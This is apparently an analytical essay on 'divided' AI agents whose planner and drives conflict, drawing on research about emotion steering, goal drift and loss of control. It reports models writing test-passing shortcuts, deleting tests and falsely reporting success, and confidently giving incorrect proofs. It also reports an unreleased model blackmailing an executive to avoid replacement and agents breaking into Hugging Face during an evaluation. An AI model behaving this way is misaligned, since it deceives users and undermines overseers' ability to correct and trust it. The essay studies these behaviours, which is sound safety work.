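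Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, boosting "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and boosting "calm" made it cheat less.

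The researchers also tested an early, unreleased version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Boosting "desperate" raised that rate and boosting "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had less straightforward effects. For example, a moderate boost to "anger" increased blackmail, but a large one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

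These experiments provide causal evidence, because the researchers changed the pattern and the amount of cheating changed with it. They don't show whether desperation overrides the model's judgement or alters it. Lowering "calm" produced capitalised outbursts and questions such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic therefore warns that the pattern can shape behaviour without any visible sign in the text. If the model reasoned methodically towards the shortcut, the planner may have been persuaded, as the smoker was at the wedding. If it reasoned towards an honest solution and took the shortcut anyway, the pattern may have overridden the planner. It is also possible that the written reasoning never reflected how the model made its decision.

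Researchers could test whether desperation acts against the model's judgement or changes it by boosting the "desperate" pattern and asking the model whether a shortcut of this kind would be acceptable to the user. If the model cheated more but still answered no, desperation would be acting as a drive against its judgement. If it also became more likely to call the shortcut acceptable, desperation would be working through the planner. An artificial boost may be stronger than anything that failed attempts produce, so researchers would also need to know how much the pattern contributes at its natural strength. They could measure this more directly by suppressing the pattern in runs where it had risen by itself.

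Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns follow the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming passage and can switch to a character's emotion and back. So the desperation, unlike hunger, does not seem to persist continuously. But a record of four failures in the session's text could reactivate the pattern each time the model processes it. If so, a coding agent that restarted from a clean copy of the program, with no record of its failures, should be less likely to cheat.

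Mythos Preview showed similar readings over much longer periods. In one session, a tool it needed to answer a simple question returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the fault. The "frustrated" pattern peaked early and "desperate" rose slowly, while the model commented in its code on how desperate its methods were becoming. In another session, it had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It soon recognised that the problem was underspecified but kept trying, and "desperate" fell when it settled on proving only a trivial case. It returned to that approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect proof. Anthropic reports that such readings sometimes rose before the model cheated. Without steering, these are correlations, and a hard task could cause both the readings and the cheating.

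The role-play explanation is more serious here than for answer thrashing. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and its assistant persona to a character. A model that has learned how desperate characters behave may cut corners because that is how such a story continues. The cheating could still do harm, since the shortcut goes into a real program either way. But if so, developers might do better to alter the character than to strengthen the planner.

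A model may also play a role because it recognises a test. Anthropic studied this in Opus 4.6 by suppressing an internal pattern that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned much less often that it might be in a test. It still almost never misbehaved in three staged scenarios, one of them about blackmail, but it misbehaved more in broader audits, mainly by going along with harmful requests. Anthropic also found signs that the model often still recognised the blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. Repeating the desperation experiments with the same kind of suppression would show whether "desperate" increases cheating only when the model thinks the task is a test.

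### Calling an act wrong and doing it

None of these results is a clear case of akrasia. A model that asks whether it is supposed to cheat is treating cheating as possibly part of the task, so cheating may not go against its judgement. The false proof of the inequality is closer, because the model had already identified the flaw in the problem. But it made many attempts between finding the flaw and giving the proof, and its own reasoning may have led it to believe the proof by then.

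To test the coding agent convincingly, developers would ask it, just before each command, whether that command was acceptable. They would also run versions in which the user had said that the failing tests were out of date. An agent that condemned the deletion in both cases might only be reciting a rule. If it condemned the deletion only when the tests still mattered, its answer would depend on the facts, as a planner's judgement should.

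Suppose that 90 of 100 copies condemned the deletion on these grounds, and 30 of those 90 deleted the tests in their next command. To rule out plain error, developers would check what the 30 commands had in common. To test whether the verdict had any influence, they would replace it with its opposite in some copies and see whether more of them deleted the tests. To check for role-play, they would compare sessions that looked like a staged dilemma with sessions that looked like ordinary work. If a firmer instruction to act on the verdict reduced the 30 to 5, most of the copies that deleted the tests could have refrained under slightly different conditions, which is about as close as such a test could come to showing that they acted freely.

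An agent can also do serious harm without such a conflict. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Training with reward could produce an interest in the scorer, but this motive does not show whether the agents judged the attack to be wrong. If their planning served that aim throughout, they had no internal conflict.

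## Whether a divided agent's goals stay stable

An agent's goals are stable if they persist through time, pressure and changes to the agent itself. The coding agent cannot rewrite its own network, so its pull towards passing tests lasts until its developers retrain it. A more capable agent might find such a pull in itself and remove it. If capable agents usually did this, conflict would be temporary, and a divided agent's goals would be a poor guide to its later goals.

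### The argument that a capable agent will end its own conflict

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can see that its planner and its drive favour different acts.
2. The conflict costs both of them something.
3. The agent can change itself.
4. Some part of the agent has the power and the motive to end the conflict.

If all four hold, the agent should end up with a single set of goals. Much of this reasoning comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short conference talk. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without becoming better off by his own standards. Competition and natural selection act only against weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a system that examines its own structure could look for every such weakness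 in advance and remove those that are worth the resources needed to fix them. Omohundro adds that irrationality in a whole agent often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational on their own.

He also doubts that designers could prevent this. If they gave a system a revulsion at changing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the changed version.

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Steven Byrnes uses himself as an example of a divided agent. He likes the idea of eating candy because it tastes good, but also the idea of not eating it because that is healthy. If he could edit his brain, he would seriously consider making candy less delicious. Since he can't, he can wait until he isn't hungry, throw out all his candy and make it harder to buy more. Byrnes expects the same instability in an AI whose reward is supposed to produce a balance of motivations. One motivation could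 shut out the others, and the AI's developers might be unable to predict which.

### Where the premises are weak

People often correct an inconsistency once they notice it. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Kaj Sotala gives the example of someone who learns that doing his chores in a different order would save time, and switches. But Wei Dai's number theorist never noticed that he was pursuing status, and a coding agent whose goal of passing tests formed through habit would find no conflict in its reasoning. Omohundro argues that a system has good reason to study itself closely before it changes anything. That gives it a motive to look for conflicts, but it may still miss some.

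A conflict can also harm only one side. One reader of *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes a man who got drunk at a party and can't work the next morning. This frustrated his wish to be productive but satisfied his wish to have fun. He may still give up drinking, because the harmed motive is the one directed at the future, but ending the conflict this way may not benefit both motives.

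An agent with full access to its own code might still be unable to make its goals permanent, a difficulty discussed in response to Anna Salamon's post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. Intelligence involves making unexpected discoveries, and it is unclear whether even a very capable agent could foresee its discoveries well enough to stop them from unsettling its goals. In Byrnes's example, an AI is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and concludes that ants matter as much as people.

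An agent might also be able to change itself but choose not to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens people. This argument matters most for an agent that could end its conflict only by building a very different successor. An agent that removed one craving but kept its abilities and other aims would face much less of this risk.

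### Why the argument does not pick a winner

Omohundro holds that AIs will protect their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent that wants to maximise one function would score lower on it after switching to another. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess robot that resists being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

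If a robot has one part that values chess and another that values checkers, each part has the same reason to delete the other. Goal preservation explains why each part would defend its own goal, but not which goal would survive.

The weaker part may settle for a compromise. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a defeated military system would accept changes that kept some of its goals if the alternative was destruction, and that a very poor system might promote a marketer's products for payment. Similarly, a planner might tolerate a drive it could not beat.

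Motives that take the future into account have an advantage over those that don't. On the morning after a party, a man can promise to stop drinking, and his wish to have fun is too short-term to prevent it. In theory, the long-term motive should therefore win. The reader who gives this example concedes that plenty of people go on drinking for years, probably because advertising and friends keep reviving the wish, and because people come to see partying as part of who they are, which gives the drive some long-term support too.

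A desire also has an advantage if the person approves of having it. In the discussion of Salamon's post, Byrnes says that desires a person endorses are generally in a good position to suppress the ones he disowns. A comment on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 2* makes a similar point about disgust, which a person might agree to lose if it kept interfering with his other goals.

Byrnes has seen no convincing argument for the claim, which some people make, that even a weak concern for the distant future would override a strong wish to be honest or helpful as an agent became smarter. An agent that cares about honesty now would normally reject a plan to stop caring about it, since the plan looks bad by its present standards. A lasting goal also doesn't have to be about the distant future. For example, an AI could want a person to stay in power continuously, which differs from wanting him to be in power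 eventually.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides by reasoning about a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow social norms. It might unintentionally change the norms little by little until they allowed it to fill the universe with blissful experience and nothing else. But its desire to follow norms might lead it to notice this trend and oppose it. Byrnes also reasons that a very strong reward for others' pleasure would outweigh everything else, while a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over, though he doesn't know what that strength is. He concludes that the desire for others' pleasure could take over in practice and that this is a real danger, but he no longer thinks it is unavoidable in principle.

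### When planner and drive can each block a change

A conflict may also last because neither part can impose its choice. Suppose a man's planner and drive can each veto changes to his evening routine. The numbers measure how well each routine serves each part.

| Routine | Planner | Drive | Changes neither part blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dozing in front of the television | 5 | 5 | to C |
| B: studying | 8 | 3 | none |
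| C: cooking with friends | 6 | 6 | none |
| D: drinking at the pub | 3 | 8 | none |

If he starts with television, he switches to cooking because both parts gain. The drive blocks a switch from television to studying, and the planner blocks a switch to the pub. If he starts with studying, he stays there because the planner's score would fall from 8 to 6 if he switched to cooking, so the planner blocks it. If he starts with the pub, he stays there because the drive would lose by a switch to cooking and blocks it. Four men with the same planner and drive can therefore end up with three different routines, depending only on where they started.

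No single ranking of the routines explains this. The man will not swap A for B or B for A, but he is not indifferent between them. If he were, he should prefer C to B, since C is better than A for both parts, and he doesn't. Economists call such preferences incomplete, because for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a group of subagents of this kind, each with a veto, can describe systems whose preferences depend on their history, such as markets. Nobody can lead such a system in circles, as happens to the agent in Omohundro's example of the three cities, because it accepts a change only if the change benefits at least one part and harms none. This makes the second premise of the argument for self-unification much weaker, because an agent can be divided without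 being exploitable.

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued against this picture in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Vetoes can stop both parts from gaining. Suppose the man is at A and none of his friends can cook, so only B and D are available. The vetoes keep him at A, where each part gets 5. If the parts agreed to toss a coin between B and D, each would expect (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5. The agreement has to be binding, because if the coin landed on studying, the drive would expect only 3 and would veto the move if it still could.

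Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to make such agreements in advance, and that an agent whose subagents do so will tend to act as if it had a single utility function. In the example, making an agreement means fixing how much weight each part's score gets. Of the four routines, B is best if the planner's score gets more than 60% of the weight, C if it gets between 40% and 60%, and D if it gets less than 40%.

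The incentive to agree does not determine these weights. Starting from A, both parts gain from any coin that gives studying a chance between 40% and 60%, so they still have to bargain over the odds. Starting from B, the parts can't make a deal, because every alternative gives the planner less than the 8 it already has. A man who began with studying would look like a unified agent with a strong planner, while a man with the same parts who began at the pub would look like one with a strong drive. A drive that responds only to present cues can't bargain over tomorrow's coin toss, so the planner would have to bind the agent on its own, for example by paying for a course that he can't cancel.

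### Whether coherence theorems force a single utility function

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximise the expected value of one utility function or else do worse than it could by its own standards. His reason is that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid such losses. This challenges the many arguments about AI that cite coherence theorems as proof that agents must maximise expected utility.

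The usual threat to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to an option it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose the man no longer has vetoes and switches freely whenever he has no preference between two routines. He moves from C to B, and later from B to A. Each step seems acceptable, but he has gone from 6 each to 5 each. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. At B, the man remembers giving up C (cooking), so he refuses to move to A (television). The rule protects him without requiring him to decide whether B is better than C. However, he has to remember past options, which an AI agent that starts each session afresh might not be able to do.

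The coin toss does not refute Thornley, because the man can accept the toss at A on the grounds that it benefits both parts and still have no ranking of studying against cooking. Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent sometimes has a reason to commit itself in advance, and if it foresees enough such opportunities, it may fill in most of its missing preferences. Whether it does so depends on which choices it expects and whether it can bind both parts. Neither side measures how often real agents meet these conditions.

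Thornley (2025) has since proposed using incomplete preferences deliberately. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, he suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer doing a task well to doing it badly over the same period, but would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would ignore how likely each length was when choosing what to do. The proposal therefore depends on the agent's preferences staying incomplete.

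Salamon suspects that a maximiser of one fixed utility function is only one of several stable forms a mind could take. Her tentative example of another is an economy, which has no fixed goals because money and influence keep changing hands. A farmer who fears a flood spends his savings on defences. If no flood comes, he has less money left to influence what the economy produces, so the economy's goals in dry years depend on how likely a flood seemed. Economies still become more capable over time. Salamon says she has no mathematics for how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders, but she knows of none for how a utility maximiser would stop a new goal from taking over some of its processors either.

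*Contra “Strong Coherence”* gives a reason to expect a system that learns from reward to have several goals. If reward strengthens values that influence decisions only in certain contexts, someone who likes dogs and diamonds can plan sensibly to get both without applying one utility function everywhere. The argument depends on a disputed theory of how values form.

A unified agent may even create new divisions. A commenter on Salamon's post imagines a mind whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics. Other branches are useful for this, and supervising researchers takes a lot of work, so the mind might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general.

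### Inconsistency as protection

*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* (2026) suggests that inconsistency, which has so far looked at best harmless, can be useful. It was written in an alignment research programme under the mentorship of Richard Ngo. It starts from an agent that can check its goals only through its own internal states. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can only observe that there seem to be many, so it could satisfy itself by connecting its sensors to a simulator that shows it an endless stream of paperclips. The proposal's term for this is internal reward-hacking, and its question is why people don't do it more.

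The proposal's main example is Alice, who wants to be successful but can only track how successful she feels. She applies to an easy university because a rejection from a prestigious one would make her feel like a failure. If she also wants to be someone her friend considers successful, she feels guilty about avoiding the harder application and sends it. The conflict makes her feel worse but improves her chances of real success. In the simplest model, Alice chooses each act according to one of two sets of preferences, picked at random in proportion to how strongly she identifies with each.

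The follow-up, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, drops most of the randomness and has preferences compete for attention. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, guilt may keep the losing preference on his mind until he donates to an animal charity. If he refuses it, he may try harder to show his gratitude in other ways. Each preference limits how far he can go in satisfying the other.

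A reader objected that most people do game their own rewards a lot, and that the rest care about the real thing rather than the reward. The author agreed that gaming is the default and said the puzzle is why people don't do it to the point of death. Omohundro had already given an answer similar to the reader's. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter can just increase the number, but changing the counter doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win games in the world. A defender of the proposal would have to reply that an agent with access only to its internal states cannot directly represent the goal of winning games in the world.

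It is also doubtful that the benefit comes from inconsistency. Alice has two measures of success, and gaming both is harder than gaming one. An agent that consistently gave each measure half the weight would get similar protection without any conflict. A good enough simulator could also game both, by showing Alice an admiring friend as well as a degree. The idea is still untested, and the author says the next step is to formalise it. A simple experiment could compare three sets of agents in a world where each measure can be gamed separately: one set with a single measure, one with a fixed average of two, and one that switches between the two. The third set would have to do better than the second to show that inconsistency itself gives protection.

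### Parts that override the planner

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a different kind of protection, based partly on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. In his model, a default planning subagent looks for the best thing to do and does it. Other subagents, called protectors, have learned from past disasters, and one of them overrides the plan if it seems to be leading towards a similar disaster.

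Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he has no time left for himself, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. Eric's planning part may see a better solution, but it cannot overrule the protectors and has no direct access to their goals.

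This account reverses the first premise of the argument for self-unification. Eric's planner can see the conflict and still be wrong about it, because the protector may be responding to a danger the planner has overlooked. Sotala therefore describes akrasia as disagreement between subagents. The person keeps an old habit because the mind as a whole isn't convinced that a new one would be better, even if one part is. Conflict can end when a protector becomes convinced, through therapy or experience, that the danger has passed. The protector then remains but becomes less extreme.

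Sotala also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on why people lack direct control over their drives. Minsky once kept himself awake at work by imagining that a rival was about to solve his problem, which made him angry. He argues that if his wish to work could have switched off sleep directly, he would soon have worn out his body. On this view, evolution removed such direct connections because any part that could take full control would have killed the animal.

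The danger Minsky describes is real, since people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly. But his evolutionary account is speculation. Sotala's theory can explain almost any stubborn behaviour after the fact by adding another protector. It would gain support if therapists could identify in advance which feared outcome a habit was preventing, remove only that fear, and see the habit disappear.

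In the coding agent, a protector might be a learned reluctance to delete files. If the planner wrongly concluded that the three failing tests were out of date, this reluctance would stop it from making the serious mistake of deleting them. An agent that removed every drive its planner disowned would lose this safeguard along with the pull towards tampering.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

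Experiments on language models have tested whether an agent keeps to a goal over a long task, which is more modest than self-unification. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. The models then traded in a simulated stock market that pushed them towards competing objectives.

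The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted from its goal to some extent. Drift was correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text as it got longer.

That correlation suggests a general drive to copy earlier patterns, whatever goal they served, rather than a rival goal such as profit. The small Gemma model that repeated the most frequent action in its record behaved similarly. But the instruction also becomes a smaller part of the text as the task goes on, so its influence may simply have weakened.

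*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals, even under adversarial pressure. But when the researchers started them from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A model's success at prioritising its system prompt in other tests was a poor predictor of whether it would resist. Early results from a simulated emergency room, where the models had to prioritise patients, were similar.

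These models did not drift much on their own, so the result is poor evidence for a standing drive towards the competing objective. The record of earlier acts seems to have pulled them towards it, much as one lapse leads to another in a cascade, although the earlier lapses were not the models' own. A model might also have taken the record as evidence of what its user now wanted, in which case its planner changed its plan without being overridden.

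A second follow-up, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), comes closest to showing a rival drive. It gave coding agents realistic multi-step tasks and a system prompt rule that conflicted with another value. Comments in the code could add pressure to break the rule. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule more often when it went against values such as security and privacy than when it favoured them. Pressure and accumulated text both made violations more likely.

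If an instruction's influence merely faded, it should fade about equally in both directions. The asymmetry shows that something in the models, probably from training, favours security and privacy. This could be a drive that overcomes a planner still committed to the rule, or equally a single set of preferences in which security outweighs obedience once the comments have made the risk more prominent. Both explanations predict the same asymmetry, so the rate of violations can't be used to tell them apart.

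Developers could tell them apart in the billing program. They would let the coding agent work until it began to break a rule, then copy it. They would repeat the original instruction to some copies and give the others an irrelevant passage of the same length. If repeating the instruction restored the agent's behaviour whatever the rule was, the instruction's influence had probably weakened. If violations continued only for rules that opposed security, developers could ask the agent for a verdict before each command, as in the akrasia test described earlier. Its answers would help show whether its judgement had changed or it was acting against its judgement.

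## Whether people keep control of a divided agent

If an agent can stay divided for a long time, people have to direct it while its planner and drive still disagree. The worry that they will fail rests on three premises:

1. People steer an agent mainly through its planner, by giving it instructions and reasons.
2. A drive that can decide what the agent does breaks the link between the planner's decision and the act.
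3. The break may appear only when the stakes are high, because the planner wins the easier contests.

If all three are true, people could watch an agent follow instructions for months and then lose control of it when control mattered most. Nobody has tested the whole argument, but some recent experiments provide evidence about parts of it.

### What people lose when they lose control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. This definition separates control over an agent from control over the things people care about. If the coding agent deletes the three tests, but the user notices, restores them and repairs the program by hand, customers still get correct bills. The user has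 lost control of the agent for a few minutes but not of the billing. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

On this account, control has four requirements. First, the user must be able to set and change goals, for example by calling off the repair. Second, the user needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, such as reading each edit and then accepting or rejecting it. Third, there must be enough possible responses to deal with whatever comes up, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. A heating system that can't warm a room during a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Fourth, goals must be sufficiently aligned where they affect each other. A delivery company needs its drivers' goals to fit its own (vertical alignment)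 and the goals of drivers who share a truck to fit each other (horizontal alignment). A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't need to fit the company's goals if he practises outside working hours.

Checking only the planner for vertical alignment can miss a conflict between a divided agent's drive and the user's goal. The coding agent's planner shares the user's goal of a correct program, and the drive to pass tests does no harm while the agent can still find an honest fix. After four failed attempts, the drive and the user's goal conflict over which command the agent should run next.

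*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also describes three degrees of loss, taken from earlier work. A deviation does little harm and is easy to end. A bounded loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it. A strict loss of control does severe harm and is hard to end.

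Deleting three tests is a deviation. A short-sighted drive could do severe harm with a single command if the agent had access to the only copy of the customer records. But harm that continues despite people's efforts to stop it usually takes planning, so the drive would have to engage the planner, or the planner would have to share its aim. The argument from division is therefore a better reason to expect deviations and bounded losses than strict losses.

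### Whether people steer through the planner

Instructions and reasons are useful only if the planner's conclusions affect what the agent does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that changing a model's written reasoning strongly changes which action it prefers. Inserting a single suggested action into the reasoning was enough to shift the preference. But explicit information about the model's situation did not always guide its action, and its choice rarely changed when its beliefs were corrected. People can therefore influence a model's actions by changing its reasoning text, but the changes may not work by giving a planner better reasons.

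*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined three kinds of model for internal activity that controls their safety judgements and activity that controls their actions. The two overlapped more than chance would predict, but only partly. In one layer of a Mistral model, pushing the activity that controls action had an effect of 0.02381 on the paper's scale. Removing the component it shared with judgement left the effect almost unchanged, at 0.02395. The shared component alone had about half the effect, at 0.01134. Judgement and action are connected in these models, but changing the judgement may not change the action. This gap might come from a drive, or the model might simply have learned the two computations separately.

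Making an agent deliberate more doesn't necessarily give its planner more authority. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that were free to question themselves before acting with agents that had to. Compulsory questioning lowered the share of failures that agents attributed to impulse or craving from 39.4% to 35.6%, and raised the share they attributed to costs and benefits from 32.6% to 36.1%. But it also multiplied the odds of failure by 1.10, which would raise a 20% failure rate to about 21.6%. The researchers suggest that deliberation kept the agents' attention on the temptation. The effect is small, but developers should measure whether restating a decision helps the coding agent before they rely on it.

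The main reply to the argument is that people don't have to go through the planner. Training changes the whole network, so developers can weaken a drive directly. The user can also lock files or stop the run. This reply is correct, so the argument applies to everyday direction rather than to every form of outside control. But developers can train against a drive only after they have noticed it or guessed that it exists, and a user can't retrain the agent mid-session.

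Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, also doubt that training changes a model very deeply. They compare a language model to Freud's picture of the mind, in which the id supplies instinctual desires, the superego holds the norms a person has absorbed, and the ego mediates between them. In their analogy, a model absorbs human desires, including violent ones, from the texts it first learns from, and later training with human feedback adds a thin layer of norms. They think capable systems also tend to develop aims such as self-preservation, and that better texts would not remove these aims.

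If the layer is thin, retraining the coding agent may leave its pull towards passing tests in place and only strengthen what restrains it. Developers would then be relying on something like self-control after all. However, Mossakowski and Grass argue by analogy, and training probably changes agents more deeply in some cases than in others. The coding agent's pull came from training with reward, so similar training with better checks might well reduce it.

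### Whether the break waits for high stakes

Gul and Pesendorfer's model can help test the premise about high stakes. For the coding agent, an honest repair had a planner's value of 10 and a pull of 2, while tampering had a value of 0 and a pull of 9. If higher stakes double all four numbers, the repair still has the higher total, 24 to 18. If they double only the pull of tampering, tampering wins by 18 to 12. So high stakes are dangerous only if they strengthen the drive more than they strengthen the planner's reasons to resist.

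It is unclear whether a drive is more likely to override the planner when the stakes are high. If an agent is writing billing software, a larger customer base gives its planner more reason to avoid wrong bills but has no obvious effect on its drive to pass tests. A long record of failures may strengthen that drive even if the program is a school exercise. The drive may therefore win on occasions that are unusual for some reason other than their importance. An agent could pass realistic tests with high stakes and then fail on a dull task that happened to be long and frustrating. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence that high stakes favor the drive, because nobody has shown that the agents' planners opposed the break-in.

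Testing the premise directly would require situations with real danger. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results would generalise well from the test setting to real use, and they suspect that researchers could not responsibly run one for the most dangerous abilities. The claim that a break will appear only at high stakes is therefore hard to confirm, and staged tests in which no break appears can't refute it.

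### How strong the evidence of loss of control is

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting reward in ways the developers did not intend). Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would generalise. The team concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

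Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, although some of the behaviour might have been pattern matching prompted by an artificial setting. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study met the standard for a stronger judgement that a property was present. The overall assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is out of date for the most capable agents. The researchers selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet the overall judgement was still weak.

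In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored each model on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and ability to carry on despite monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A low score on one factor therefore offsets high scores on the others. For example, a model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, the same as a model with 0.4 on all three.

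They compared these results with how often the models failed in contained simulations with 400 test cases. A model failed if it achieved a harmful objective and a monitor missed it. The correlation was 0.84 across the 13 models, but only 0.57 for individual models on individual scenarios. They built the scenarios from the same aspects of behaviour they had scored, so some correlation is unsurprising. This is good evidence that the scores predict behaviour in simulations of this kind, and weaker evidence about real deployments.

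Neither assessment measures whether a model is divided. A model gets the same score for a motive whether the motive belongs to its planner or to a drive the planner is trying to restrain, although the two cases would need different remedies.

### Four combinations of planner and drive

The planner and the drive can each accept or oppose what people want, which gives four cases for the coding agent.

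| Planner | Drive | What happens | What can keep the agent honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | An honest repair is within reach and would also make the tests pass | Ordinary instructions |
| Accepts | Opposes | The planner chooses the repair, but the drive pulls towards deleting the tests | A stronger planner, or a lock on the files |
| Opposes | Accepts | The planner decides to delete the tests and report success, but a learned reluctance to delete files holds the agent back | The drive, or outside checks |
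| Opposes | Opposes | Planner and drive both favour deletion and a false report | Outside checks alone |

Strengthening the planner helps if only the drive opposes what the user wants, but does harm if the planner is the only part opposed. Suppose that exactly one of the two parts accepts what the user wants, that this part is the planner in a share *q* of agents, and that the planner prevails with probability *p*. The chance that the agent does what the user wants is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the planner is the accepting part in 80% of agents, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 increases that chance from 62% to 74%. If it is the accepting part in only 40%, the same change lowers the chance from 46% to 42%. Developers therefore need good evidence about a planner's goals before they strengthen it.

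Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that this caution is justified. They found that versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason at length before answering were more capable than versions that don't, but also scored higher for misaligned motives. If written reasoning makes a planner stronger, the stronger planner did not make these models safer. But the comparison covers only three models from one family.

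An agent whose planner and drive both oppose the user is more dangerous than a divided agent with the same planner. Its drive doesn't resist the harmful plan, so the agent puts all its effort into the plan and never abandons it halfway or contradicts itself in ways that might alert the user. Only outside checks can prevent the harm, whereas a divided agent's drive sometimes prevents it without them.

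This comparison holds only while the planner's aims stay the same. A thief whose caution restrains a murderous temper is divided, but he is more dangerous than a shoplifter with no inner conflict. A drive is also a clumsy safeguard, because it doesn't adjust when the facts change. If the three tests really were out of date, the coding agent's reluctance to delete files would interfere with a reasonable request. A capable planner that keeps running into this reluctance also has a reason to remove it.

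### Huckleberry Finn

In the third case, the drive is a safeguard because what people want is good. When it isn't, a drive can push the agent toward the right action while both the planner and the people directing the agent are wrong.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape. Huck accepts what his society has taught him about slavery, so he thinks he is doing wrong and decides to hand Jim over. But when men looking for runaway slaves want to search the raft, he can't go through with it. He leads them to believe that the man on board is his father, who has smallpox, and they keep away.

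Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. Llobera (2017), in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona*, quotes their definition, which covers cases where an agent acts against their best judgement and the act is better than the one that judgement recommends. Jonathan Bennett had earlier read Huck's case as a conflict between ethics and sympathy. Arpaly and Schroeder think that Huck acts for a moral reason without being aware that he is doing so, and not merely from a warm feeling that happens to lead him to the right act.

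In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly concludes that someone can be more rational in acting against her best judgement than in following it, because the judgement may itself be badly irrational. Deliberation is one way of responding to reasons, and it can miss reasons that a person responds to in other ways.

Philosophers disagree about why Huck deserves praise. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a popular explanation, that people are responsible for conduct that reveals what they truly care about, even if they don't endorse it or know about it. On this view, Huck's lie expresses his real self better than his judgement does. But the paper concludes that philosophers who assess people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves.

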